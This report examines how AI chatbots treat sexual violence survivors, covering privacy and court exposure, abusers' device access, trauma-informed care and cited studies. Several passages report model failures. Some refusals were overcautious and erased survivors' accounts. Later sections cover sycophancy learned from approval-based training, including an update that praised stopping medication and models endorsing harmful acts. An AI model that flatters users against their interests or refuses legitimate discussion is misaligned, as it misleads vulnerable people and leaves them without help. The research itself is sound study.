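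Employers and schools can also be watching. Under OpenAI's terms, the administrators of a business account may be able to read what its users write, so an employee who asks about her manager's harassment on a work account may be disclosing it to the manager's colleagues. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects a serious safety concern. Although reasonable in most families, these alerts are frightening for a child abused by a parent.

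### Police, courts and therapist privilege

Police can obtain conversations. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January, requires American authorities to have a search warrant or its equivalent to see what a user wrote. OpenAI may hand over data without one in an emergency that risks death or serious injury. It tells the user before it complies with a demand, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances. Google also processes users' information to answer governments' legal requests. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from an earlier version of Anthropic's privacy policy that allowed disclosure in connection with litigation, or to protect someone's health and safety.

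OpenAI also contacts the police on its own initiative when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. This takes judgment, and the company can report too readily or not readily enough. In June 2025 its software detected the account of a Canadian teenager, and OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that staff had considered whether to refer the account to law enforcement. They banned it without telling the police. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police allege that the same person killed eight people the following February. The case gives OpenAI good reason to report more readily, which may save lives but may also make it riskier for a survivor to write that she wants her rapist dead.

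Most survivors have more reason to worry about a court case than a police referral. A custody dispute, a claim against an employer or a rape trial can make someone's private words relevant. In the United States, a rule of evidence called privilege gives therapy patients some protection. They can refuse to reveal what they told their therapist and stop the therapist from revealing it. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had gone to a licensed social worker for counselling after she shot a man dead, and his family wanted the notes. The Court refused, reasoning that treatment depends on trust and that patients would hold back if a court could later read the record.

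The same reasoning could support a privilege for chatbots, since people who confide in them also want to speak freely. But the existing rule protects confidential communication with a licensed professional for diagnosis or treatment. A general assistant has no licence, and its user is not a patient. She has also accepted terms that let the company read and disclose her words. Therapist privilege has exceptions that vary from place to place. A patient may lose it, for instance, by making her mental health an issue in the case. But she starts with a protection that chatbot users normally lack. Holden warns survivors that a court case can expose their conversations with chatbots, and that most chatbots do not comply with HIPAA, the American medical privacy law.

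*Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) describes how a defence lawyer might use a chatbot transcript against a survivor. If she had asked the chatbot whether what happened to her counted as assault, the lawyer could ask the jury how they can be sure it did when she was not. This is particularly unkind because one attraction of a chatbot is that she can ask that question without claiming anything. A transcript may also help her, since a dated message from the morning after an assault could support her account years later, unless the other side can argue that the chatbot's replies shaped what she remembers.

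When Lubbe and Epstein wrote, a court order required OpenAI to keep even deleted chats as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. They feared that the record would be permanent. OpenAI said at the time that it was storing the data securely and would resist attempts to access it. According to OpenAI's current pages, deleted chats are again normally removed within 30 days. But the order showed that a lawsuit can suspend the deletion a survivor is relying on, even if she has no part in the case.

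### When an abuser has the password

Retention periods and warrants offer a survivor little protection if the person she fears can pick up her phone. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 85% of American domestic violence practitioners had worked with clients whose abusers used technology against them. The paper also lists 28 methods abusers use, compiled from earlier research. Some need no skill, such as looking through an unlocked phone, knowing the PIN or guessing the answer to a password recovery question. Others include spyware, screen recorders, keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) and shared cloud storage.

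A chat history can reveal more to a controlling partner than a search history. Where a search history might show that a woman looked up a refuge, her chats might show why she wants to leave, whom she has told, where she would go and on which day. A partner with the password can read all this from any device. A temporary chat stays out of the visible history, but it doesn't protect against a screen recorder or a keylogger. Deleting everything can also be dangerous, because the partner may notice the empty history and demand an explanation.

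For someone living with an abuser, whether anyone is watching depends mainly on the device she uses. The companies' rules on staff access to chats and on training models with them don't address the risk that he is monitoring that device. The safest choice may be a device he has never handled and an account he doesn't know about, if she can get them.

### What the models write

Researchers can measure whether a language model's output contains blame, although it is disputed whether the model can hold an opinion of anyone. The most relevant test is *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026), by Peleg-Koriat and colleagues in the *Journal of Interpersonal Violence*. It looks for rape myths, widely held false beliefs that excuse sexual violence or blame the victim, in models' answers about intimate images shared without consent. According to a summary on the medical education site Omnicuris, the researchers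 gave ten short scenarios to four models: Grok 3, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios varied in how long the couple had been together, what part the survivor had played and how much of her body the images showed.

All four models put most of the blame on the person who shared the images. Grok 3's answers agreed with rape myths the most, especially in the more complicated scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's the least. Claude 4 Sonnet often refused to answer when the images were more explicit. Omnicuris doesn't report how large the differences between models were, and ten scenarios is a small sample, so it would be unwise to choose an assistant based on this ranking. All four models have since been superseded.

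The main result is fairly encouraging, since these models did not side with the perpetrator. But a reply that condemns the man who posted the pictures can still hurt the survivor if it also questions why she sent them. A company may intend a refusal as caution, but a woman who has just described the images that humiliated her may conclude that the subject is too dirty to discuss.

Language models can also show stigma towards particular diagnoses. In a 2025 study, Jared Moore and colleagues gave models, including GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. The tested models are now old, and PTSD was not one of the conditions.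 But drinking problems are common among people with PTSD, so a survivor may receive sympathy for the assault and less sympathy for drinking to cope with it. The study cannot show whether this happens, because answering a survey question about a stranger is a different task from replying to the person herself.

An assistant that doesn't blame the user can also still give bad help. Prakash and colleagues collected 1,183 questions about abuse through technology from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and chose 193 that covered every type and means of abuse on their list. They put these to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two purpose-built chatbots, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% left out critical safety warnings. For example, GPT-4o recommended a VPN to people worried about spyware on their phones, but a VPN hides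 internet traffic and doesn't stop a program that is already reading the screen.

The 81% sounds worse than it is because it counts incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. Each model also replied only once, whereas a real user could ask a follow-up question. On the other hand, the researchers' instructions stressed survivors' safety, which an ordinary user would probably not think to do. The missing warnings are the more serious finding. Removing spyware or blocking a number can alert an abuser that his partner has found him out, and some of the 114 survivors who reviewed the answers worried that they did not account for the risk that he would escalate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are no longer current, and newer models may well do better on the technical points.

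Of the 193 questions, 54 seemed to come from people who wanted to commit abuse, such as one asking for spyware that works on a particular iPhone. An assistant that never judged its users would help a controlling husband as readily as his wife. To protect her, it has to assess who is asking and why, and it will sometimes make mistakes. For example, it may refuse to help a survivor who asks how stalkers track phones because she wants to stop one from tracking hers.

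### Misreading a survivor's account

Two small projects suggest that language models can miss how hard a survivor's life still is. Sachiko Kita, who directs the Institute of Trauma Recovery in Japan, built a tool that uses interview transcripts to classify how far survivors have recovered. Her team tried it on 17 Japanese survivors, and its agreement with trained interviewers was very low. According to Kita, whom Holden quotes, if a survivor described overwhelming emotions again and again but ended on one hopeful sentence, the tool tended to place her in a more recovered state.

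This error matters because people often end a painful story on a brave note, out of politeness or habit. An assistant that gave too much weight to that last sentence might congratulate someone who needed to hear that things were still very hard. However, Kita's account doesn't include an agreement figure or name the model. Her interviewers had also met the survivors, while the tool had only the words, as would any assistant that works from typed text.

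In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues used two small Meta models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. Human coders had identified 41 themes and merged them into 11. The models produced an average of 3,072 themes per run over 118 runs. They found an average of 71% of the 11 human themes, but only 10% of their themes matched anything the human coders had written down.

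Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other 90% may have been sound observations that the human coders missed. They also used software to decide which themes matched, so the 10% depends partly on where they set the threshold. These models are also far smaller than the ones that run ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the figures are weak evidence of how well those assistants understand a survivor. The models' safety restrictions also caused what Zhu and colleagues call "substantial narrative erasure", in which parts of the men's experience dropped out of the analysis, and this finding is more likely to apply to the larger models. Claude 4 Sonnet's refusals in the study of intimate images are a similar failure, because restrictions meant to prevent harm again interfered with an account of it.

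### What an honest notice would say

It is mostly true that no one is watching when a survivor types to a general assistant. There is normally no person reading along, and the laboratory effect seems to depend on that. But someone may read the conversation later. It is also true that the assistant will not judge her as an acquaintance might, by gossiping about her at a family dinner or looking at her differently next week. Its replies may still be judgmental, though, and software evaluates her by scoring conversations for breaches of the rules. Anthropic keeps a flagged conversation for up to two years and its scores for up to seven.

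A notice that respected these distinctions could be short:

> No person is normally reading this as you type. The company stores the conversation, software checks it, and staff may read it later. It does not have the legal protection of a talk with a therapist, and a court may be able to obtain it. Anyone who can open this device or account may be able to read it too. Replies can be wrong or unfair to you.

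Most of this is already in the companies' policies and help pages, but a survivor is unlikely to read several of those before she mentions an assault. The notice would work better at the start of a conversation, with a link to the temporary mode and a plain explanation of what that mode does not hide. Showing it when she mentions the assault would not help, because a legal warning in reply to "I was raped" would feel like the listener changing the subject.

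The 2014 experiment gives some reason to expect that people would say less after seeing such a notice, but its participants feared an observer who was supposedly listening at that moment. The possibility that an employee might read a transcript next month is a much weaker deterrent, and soldiers in the later studies still talked while on camera. They seemed to hold back on an official form that could affect their careers, which suggests that a notice would have its greatest effect where it mentions courts and other consequences.

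Kaleva and colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews with 18 American women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, recruited from states that ban abortion and states that allow it. Many of the women were unsure or mistaken about what happened to their data, but they considered chatbots a greater privacy risk than search engines or doctors. Most still shared intimate details because the answers were useful. The main exception was abortion, where the legal danger felt most real to them. All 18 had already chosen to use a chatbot, so the study leaves out anyone who avoided chatbots because of the risk.

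The study did not select these women for being survivors, and nobody in it saw a notice like the one above. Such a notice would probably change what people disclose more than whether they disclose. Some of the women already protected themselves by giving less detail, and a survivor could likewise describe the assault but leave out the names, the town and the date. She would lose little by doing so, since an assistant rarely needs a name to respond well. Some survivors would probably still close the window and tell no one, which is a loss. Experimenters could measure how often this happens by randomly showing the notice to some users and not to others.

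A company worried about that loss would do better to make the belief more accurate than to keep quiet. It could offer a temporary chat when a conversation turns to abuse, delete such chats after three days as Google does, and stop treating a thumbs-down as permission to read the conversation. It would then have less to warn users about in the notice.

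## What do trauma-informed care standards ask of a chatbot?

An accurate notice about who can read a conversation would partly meet the standards of trauma-informed care, which means running services on the assumption that trauma is common and trying not to repeat its harms. The best-known version comes from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2014).

SAMHSA wrote its framework partly because services were themselves harming survivors. Staff who restrain a patient with a history of sexual abuse, or put a neglected child in a seclusion room, can bring back the original experience. The agency drew on research and the knowledge of clinicians and of survivors who had used several kinds of service. It then posted a draft online, and just over 2,000 people responded.

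SAMHSA defines trauma in three parts: an event or set of circumstances, a person's experience of it as physically or emotionally harmful or life-threatening, and lasting adverse effects on that person's functioning or well-being. This is broader than the psychiatric definition, so years of humiliation by a parent could count. The same event may traumatise one sibling and not another, and one reason SAMHSA gives is how each person labels the event.

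The framework makes four assumptions about a trauma-informed organisation. Its people realise that trauma is widespread and that recovery is possible. They recognise the signs of trauma in clients and in each other. The organisation responds by building this knowledge into its policies and daily practice, and it actively resists re-traumatising anyone. SAMHSA borrows universal precautions from medicine, where nurses wear gloves with every patient because they cannot tell who has an infection. Staff treat everyone as a possible survivor, so nobody has to disclose trauma to be treated considerately.

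All of this describes organisations. SAMHSA lists ten areas they need to change, including leadership, budgets, staff training and evaluation. SAMHSA's *Practical Guide for Implementing a Trauma-Informed Approach* (2023) keeps that focus, with case studies of a police department and an elementary school. It also slightly loosens the definition of trauma, whose adverse effects now "may" be lasting. The guide distinguishes trauma-informed services from trauma-specific ones, which treat symptoms. A chatbot, like a police department, could therefore be trauma-informed without treating PTSD.

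A gentle reply would not be enough, however. SAMHSA warns that a referral to an insensitive programme can undo a good clinician's work. Similarly, a kind reply does limited good if the company then suspends a survivor's account because her description of childhood abuse broke a rule. The framework also covers staff, who can suffer from hearing about other people's trauma. At a chatbot company, these staff include the reviewers who read flagged conversations.

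Computer scientists have adapted the framework to software under the name trauma-informed computing. They recommend, for example, warning users before an update changes something they rely on. They caution designers without suitable training against encouraging people to describe traumatic experiences, and they do not recommend drawing out more disclosures.

### Applying the six principles

SAMHSA offers six principles instead of fixed procedures, so someone has to work out what each would mean for a chatbot.

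Safety includes both physical safety and feeling safe, and SAMHSA prioritizes how the people using a service define it. In its replies, the assistant should mostly show restraint by not repeating graphic details or asking for more, and by keeping messages short when someone is distressed. The company needs to test the assistant in long, upsetting conversations before releasing it, and to plan for users in danger. But a chatbot cannot make the user's surroundings safe, and in a typed conversation it cannot tell who else is there.

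Under the principle of trustworthiness and transparency, an assistant should be clear that it is software, admit when it has not understood, and never invent a personal history. The company should give users plain terms about their data and warn them before it changes how the assistant behaves, because a survivor who is used to one manner may otherwise find a different one overnight. A counsellor can also build trust by promising to ring on Thursday and then doing it, which may matter a great deal to someone whose trust another person has betrayed. An assistant that mostly waits for the user to type has few chances to build trust this way.

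Peer support is the principle a chatbot is least able to meet, because SAMHSA uses the term to mean support from people who have lived through trauma. Any account a chatbot gave of its own assault would be false. It can explain what happens in a survivors' group and help someone find one, and the company that makes it can pay survivors to help design and test it.

SAMHSA defines collaboration and mutuality as sharing power and decisions. An assistant can ask whether the user wants information, help with a plan or just to be heard, and respond accordingly. The company can consult survivors while it is still deciding what to build. Mutuality is harder because SAMHSA expects staff to give up some of their power over clients, and the assistant has no such power to give up. The company has it, and the user never meets the people who run the company.

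The principle of empowerment, voice and choice is meant to restore the choices that abuse takes away. A chatbot should explain the survivor's options and their likely consequences, and let her decide whether to report the abuse, leave or tell her family. It should also let her end the conversation, without asking a closing question to keep her typing. The company can make memory and deletion easy to control. But a chatbot cannot create a place in a refuge or accompany her to the police station, so some of the choices it describes may not be available to her.

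The sixth principle covers cultural, historical and gender issues. A reply should not assume that the attacker was a man, that the survivor's family will be supportive, or that calling the police is safe. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) points out that models learn mainly from English-language, Western text, so the company has to test the assistant in different languages and with people from different backgrounds. SAMHSA also values the healing power of traditional cultural ties, which an assistant can't provide because it doesn't belong to the community, even if it can describe the community's ceremonies.

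### A message that doesn't name an assault

Suppose someone's first message to a general assistant is: "Something weird happened with a friend after a party on Saturday. I just froze and waited for it to be over. I keep showering. Am I overreacting?" The writer has not mentioned sex or assault, and may not have thought of the event in those terms. A reply that follows the principles might be:

> I'm sorry, that sounds really unsettling, and it makes sense that it's still on your mind. Freezing is a common reaction when something feels frightening or overwhelming, and people don't choose it. You don't have to decide what to call this or tell me more to get support. If there was any sexual contact, some medical care works best in the first few days, and I can explain it if you'd like. We could also talk about how you've been since Saturday, or I could help you find someone to speak to in confidence.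 Are you safe where you are now?

In the reply, the assistant does not ask what the friend did. To answer, the writer would have to share the most painful detail before knowing what they will get in return. A psychiatrist taking a history needs such details to make a diagnosis, but an assistant can describe a confidential service without them. The reply ends with a question that the writer can answer in one word.

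The reply also avoids calling the event rape or assault. Either word might be correct, but the assistant has only four short sentences to go on. Even a correct label can come too early, as it did for the woman in Peterson's study whose friend called her experience rape. If labels affect how people experience an event, as SAMHSA believes, a stranger's label could harm them, particularly if it is wrong.

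There is also an argument for naming what happened. Many survivors already doubt that their experience was serious enough to seek help, and a carefully vague reply might confirm that doubt. Some people are relieved to have a word for what happened. The assistant should still not volunteer a label, but if the user asks, "Was that assault?", transparency calls for saying plainly that sexual contact without consent is assault, that freezing is not consent, and that the exact legal definition depends on where they live.

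The sentence about medical care is the most debatable because it reveals what the assistant suspects. But emergency contraception and the drugs that prevent HIV infection only work if someone takes them within days. If the assistant waits for the writer to find the right word, it could be too late for either treatment. The "if" lets the writer ignore the sentence when it doesn't apply. Some survivors might still find six sentences too many at such a moment, and others might take the mention of a confidential service as an attempt to get rid of them.

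### The principles in chatbot research

*Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens* (Kollig et al., 2026) looked for the six principles in studies of purpose-built mental health chatbots. Kollig and colleagues screened 25,857 search results, checked the references of the papers that qualified, and ended up with 38 publications on 28 chatbots. Sixteen of the chatbots followed fixed rules, nine combined rules with AI, and only one generated all its replies. The papers did not make clear how the other two worked.

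None of the 38 publications cited SAMHSA's framework. Twenty-six named at least one of its principles, usually without defining it. Only one named peer support, which users had asked for, and only two explicitly discussed culture or gender.

Kollig and colleagues also counted ideas that resembled a principle, and on this looser basis they found traces of the framework in all 38. That result means little, because the review only included papers that referred to at least one principle, directly or indirectly. The matching was also generous. For example, they counted a standard questionnaire about software's ease of use towards cultural sensitivity, on the grounds that it measures accessibility. The lack of peer support is more convincing because, even with such generous matching, just three papers mentioned even finding support from other people.

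The advice in these papers is sometimes contradictory. Some recommend anonymity, while others recommend calling users by name, which seemed to build trust. The advice also differs on whether chatbots should seem more human or be obviously robotic. Much of it has had little testing. One New Zealand team gave its chatbot a face designed to look both Māori and European, and a participant said she felt represented, but the team did not evaluate the choice. The papers described a crisis feature for only half of the chatbots, although others may have had an unreported one.

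The review provides little information about general assistants. Kollig and colleagues searched in August 2024 and included only chatbots built for mental health. One of the 28 chatbots targeted PTSD, and three quarters of the publications had no clinical patients in their samples. Some of the review's advice, such as using only content that experts have checked in advance, would not transfer to general assistants. A company can read every sentence a rule-based chatbot might produce, but ChatGPT composes a new reply each time, so OpenAI can test only a sample.

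### Why feeling safe is weak evidence of safety

Some of the same researchers also surveyed 606 chatbot users, recruited through a crowdwork site, social media and a patient portal, for the preprint *Trauma-Informed Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Lu, Guha and colleagues, 2025). Of these users, 92.9% saw their chatbot as trauma-informed and 84.5% were satisfied with it. This approval is surprising because none of the chatbot studies in the review had used the framework. More people saw their chatbot as trauma-informed than were satisfied with it, which suggests that many did not set a high bar for the term.

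Trust was the strongest predictor of whether people called their chatbot trauma-informed. Lu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.89, meaning that the odds nearly quadrupled with each step up in their measure of trust. But if everyone answered the question, only about 43 of the 606 participants did not see their chatbot as trauma-informed, so the estimate depends on a small group. Trust is also one of the framework's principles, so some link between the two was almost inevitable.

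The larger problem is that users can report how they feel but not dangers they don't know about. In the tests by Prakash and colleagues, most answers left out critical safety warnings. A survivor who doesn't know about a danger will not notice that the warning is missing, and may well rate the answer as safe. She also cannot know, when she fills in a survey, whether a lawyer will later obtain the conversation.

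Feeling safe can even increase the risk, because survivors may reveal more while the information they share is no better protected. The American Psychological Association warns that an illusion of human connection makes people more likely to disclose sensitive information. In Holden's article, Rebecca Wong, a project coordinator at New York University's Center on Violence and Recovery, makes a similar point about the false social bond that affirming replies can create.

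A survivor can also feel unsafe when she is not in danger. Someone with the heightened alertness of PTSD may take a routine security message as a sign that an abuser has broken into her account. The feeling still matters, because a survivor who feels threatened will probably stop using the chatbot.

A good study would measure both feelings and hazards. In one chatbot study that Kollig and colleagues reviewed, "perceived safety" meant whether users felt calm or anxious. Prakash and colleagues did better by having experts judge the answers and separately asking survivors whether they could act on those answers.

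### How well tested is the framework?

Research on teaching trauma-informed care to health workers has the same weakness. *Outcome measurement in trauma-informed care education across healthcare settings* reviewed how researchers evaluate this teaching and found that they rely too much on what staff say about their own knowledge and confidence soon after training. Almost no studies measured what happened to patients.

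The evidence on whole trauma-informed care programmes is thin. In *Trauma-Informed Care*, Nguyen-Feng, Behrens and Butler (2025) summarise a systematic review they worked on for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It found 12 eligible studies, in settings such as psychiatric hospitals, primary care and child welfare services. Most included staff training, which ranged from one two-hour session to a series over a year. Every study had a high risk of bias, and the reviewers could not reach a conclusion about any outcome.

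A more favourable analysis, *Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* (2025), pooled 13 randomised trials. The average effect was large, with a d of 0.72 for programmes aimed at staff and 1.03 for those aimed at service users. However, the outcomes included knowledge and awareness of trauma, which should improve right after training about trauma. Some programmes also included medical care, so part of the benefit may have come from treatment. The analysis gives some reason for optimism about teaching and clinical programmes, but little reason to expect similar benefits from a chatbot with a trauma-informed style.

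Critics also find the framework vague. *Implementing Trauma-Informed Care*, a review of 157 papers, found no overarching structure or clear theory to guide people putting it into practice. In *Does the Wide Reach of the “Trauma-informed” Model Exceed its Narrow Grasp?*, Pisl, te Meerman and colleagues (2025) argue that the framework's definition makes it circular to say that trauma is harmful, because it defines trauma as anything a person experiences as harmful that has lasting bad effects. They add that SAMHSA does not discuss the quality of the evidence for its recommendations, and that the approach may encourage people to see themselves as traumatised when a more hopeful interpretation is available.

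The point about circularity is fair, and the worry about labels is another reason for an assistant not to offer one unprompted. But Pisl and colleagues go too far in saying that the guidelines present lasting trauma as the default response to adversity. SAMHSA acknowledges at the outset that many people experience a traumatic event without lasting negative effects. Because Pisl and colleagues analyzed the language of two documents, they could identify a possible harm but not show that it happens. *Beyond a trauma-informed approach and towards shame-sensitive practice* reports a related complaint that policymakers turned tentative research findings into definite answers.

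Defenders reply that weak evidence for the approach doesn't show that it fails. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues encourage family doctors to use their clinical judgment about which parts to adopt while better studies are done. They cite the American Academy of Family Physicians, which recommends the approach with every patient, without requiring anyone to disclose a trauma history. As for vagueness, SAMHSA deliberately chose broad principles so that very different services could adapt them.

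That defence works better for individual practices than for the label "trauma-informed". Explaining options and not pressing for details take little effort, and they would be decent ways to treat someone even if the theory behind them were wrong. But a company could call almost any polite chatbot trauma-informed, and the survey by Lu and colleagues suggests that most users would agree.

### The psychologists' advisory and the missing benchmark

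In a November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association told people not to use chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, although it said they may be suitable as a supplement to ongoing therapy. It acknowledged that a chatbot may be the only private outlet some young people have. It also noted that the studies showing benefits were of chatbots and apps designed for mental health, while research on general assistants had not used methods that allow strong conclusions.

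The advisory recommends that developers persistently remind users that they are talking to an AI, suggest breaks, make chatbots seem less human and involve psychologists throughout development. It also recommends limiting the chatbot's memory so that users don't come to believe they are in a continuous relationship. This advice conflicts with several studies Kollig and colleagues reviewed, in which remembering earlier conversations helped to build trust. If a chatbot doesn't retain earlier conversations, a survivor may have to explain the assault again.

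SAMHSA's principle of choice suggests a compromise. The company could leave memory off until the survivor turns it on, then show her what the assistant has stored and let her change it. This would not fully answer the psychologists' concern, because the people who turn memory on may be the ones who most want a relationship.

None of these documents includes a method for scoring an assistant. According to Holden, as of June 2026 no validated benchmark existed for how leading chatbots respond to survivors of sexual violence. Our Wave was in the early stages of designing one for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It would test how they respond in a crisis, whether they treat survivors with equal care regardless of background or type of harm, and what they do when someone has not yet named an experience, as in the message about the party.

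Survivors would review the answers themselves, which addresses a weakness of automated scoring. The proposed criteria are accuracy, safety, trauma-informed language, resource provision, harm avoidance, trustworthiness and accessibility. Collaboration and choice are not scored separately, and rating answers doesn't show what a company does with the conversation afterwards. Survivors will also disagree with one another. An average score could hide the fact that a reply comforted half of the reviewers and upset the rest, so it would help if Our Wave also published the spread of ratings.

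Organisations already recommend chatbots without such a test. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth, one of the four chatbots that Prakash and colleagues evaluated. Their study is the closest substitute for a benchmark, and they hope others will use its data to build one. But it covers abuse through technology, where an expert can often say whether an answer is right. Experts would find it much harder to agree on the best answer to "Am I overreacting?"

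## When does validation become agreement with a harmful belief?

Validation means telling someone that their feeling makes sense, which need not mean that their belief is true. In practice, the two are hard to keep apart because people rarely write their feelings and beliefs separately. A survivor who writes "I'm so ashamed I let it happen" is reporting shame and also claiming that she let it happen. If a chatbot replies "of course you feel that way", she may reasonably take the reply as agreement with that claim.

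Validation becomes agreement when a reply treats a survivor's conclusion about herself or other people as established, often on no better evidence than how strongly she feels it. She is the authority on her feelings, and an assistant has only her account of the event and normally no reason to doubt it. But her conclusion is a belief, and it can be wrong even if the account is accurate and the feeling is entirely understandable.

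### Beliefs that keep PTSD going

Cognitive processing therapy, which the American psychologist Patricia Resick developed in the late 1980s for rape survivors, is based on the idea that people stay ill partly because of what they conclude from the trauma. Therapists call these conclusions stuck points. Some come from interpreting the event to fit an older belief. A woman who has always assumed that the world is fair may decide that an assault was her fault, since otherwise it could happen to anyone. Others come from generalizing too far, as when a woman betrayed by one man concludes that no one can be trusted. Self-blame mostly contributes to guilt and shame, while sweeping rules contribute to fear and isolation. An isolated person then has fewer chances to find out that the rule is wrong.

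A standard course takes about 12 sessions. The patient first writes a page on why she thinks the event happened and how it changed her view of herself and others. She and the therapist pick out the stuck points. She then uses worksheets to practise separating what happened, what she told herself about it and what she felt. Instead of arguing, the therapist mostly asks questions, such as what the evidence is for and against a belief, whether the patient intended what happened, and what she knew then as opposed to now. In later sessions the patient asks herself such questions.

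The question about intention matters because "fault" can mean several things. Therapists distinguish between intending harm, contributing to it unintentionally, and events nobody could have foreseen. They also try to make a grim belief more accurate rather than cheerful. For example, "No one can be trusted" might become "some people have betrayed me, and I can find out slowly who is reliable". If a woman lives with a violent husband and believes she is unsafe, her belief is accurate and therefore not a stuck point.

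Clinical guidelines recommend the therapy for PTSD. In 2008, Resick's team compared the full version with its separate parts in 150 women who had PTSD after assault or abuse. The version without a written account of the trauma worked at least as well as the full one. So people can examine these beliefs without retelling the event in detail, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to avoid asking for those details. But trained therapists asked the questions, over weeks, with patients they had assessed, so the trial cannot show that the same questions help when a chatbot asks them.

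### Three replies to "It was my fault because I froze"

Suppose a survivor has told an assistant about an assault and then writes that she is to blame because she didn't fight back. The assistant could sound kind and still agree with her: "It's hard to live with not having fought back, but you can learn to forgive yourself." People only need forgiveness for something they did wrong, so the reply accepts that she was to blame.

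The chatbot could also contradict her flatly and say, "It was not your fault. You did nothing wrong." This has more merit than the therapists' preference for questions might suggest. The survivors Peterson interviewed wanted above all to hear that it was not their fault, and in a first disclosure that may be the most useful thing anyone can tell them. But the reply doesn't address her belief that freezing made her responsible, and she will probably still believe it when the conversation ends. She can also dismiss the reassurance, with some justification, as what a chatbot tells everyone.

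A third reply might be:

> I'm sorry you're carrying so much shame about this. Freezing is a common reaction to a threat, and people don't choose it. It doesn't make you responsible for what he did. But I can see it feels like your fault, and we could talk about that together if you want to. When you say it was your fault, do you mean that you chose something, or that you wish you'd been able to stop it? It's fine to leave that for another time.

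This reply accepts that the shame is real without suggesting that she deserves it. It includes the plain statement that survivors say they want, and connects it to the reason she gives. Some evidence supports the explanation of freezing. In a 2017 study by Anna Möller and colleagues, 70% of 298 women who had attended a Stockholm clinic after a rape described significant immobility during the assault. The women were recalling their own reactions, and those who attend a clinic may differ from those who don't, but it would be hard to call such a reaction unusual.

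The question at the end uses the therapists' distinction between intention and regret. It needs careful wording because "What could you have done differently?" might start a useful discussion in a therapist's office but looks much like an accusation on a screen. Even the gentler version may be too much for a first conversation, so the reply lets her decline to answer.

"It was not your fault" also isn't true of everyone with PTSD. A soldier may have fired on a car that turned out to be carrying a family, and a driver may have been drunk when his friend died. An assistant that gives everyone the same reassurance ignores what they told it. The rape survivor's case is easier because nothing she did or didn't do could make her responsible for the attack. The argument for the third reply is also based on how therapists work, not on an experiment with chatbots, so a survivor who prefers the second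 reply isn't mistaken about what helps her.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace much of it to the way companies turn a model that predicts text into a chatbot that people like. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly as follows:

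1. The company trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, so that it writes fluently.
2. People score the model's replies, or choose the better of two.
3. Because people cannot rate millions of replies, the company usually trains a second model to predict their scores.
4. It then adjusts the first model so that its replies earn higher predicted scores.
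5. People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe and reasoning that ends somewhere comforting. Replies that agree and soothe therefore earn higher scores than they should, and the model learns to produce more of them.

Training can make a chatbot flatter users even if nobody involved wants it to. It optimizes for raters' approval, which is a proxy for something much harder to measure, such as whether the reply was good for the person a month later. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to judging a country's wellbeing by its GDP.

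In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views back to them. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined data on which replies people preferred and found that people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's views. Both the human raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

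The best-known failure came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

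The feedback button can affect how a model responds as well as the user's privacy. A survivor who presses thumbs-down because a reply questioned her belief is giving honest feedback about how the reply felt. But a model trained on millions of similar ratings can learn to stop questioning users' beliefs.

### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The paper reports that the models did so 49% more often than people. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the gap was 48%, which almost certainly means percentage points, because the paper measures it from a human rate of 39%. The models' rate would then be about 87%. The paper also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole,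 a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed the user's actions in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as deception or forgery.

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, these rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. But Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A reply that accepts a survivor's feeling could therefore come across as agreement with the survivor's belief unless it explicitly separates the two.

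The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In each, some participants received replies that endorsed the user's behaviour and others received replies that disapproved of it. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much they felt "in the right" and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

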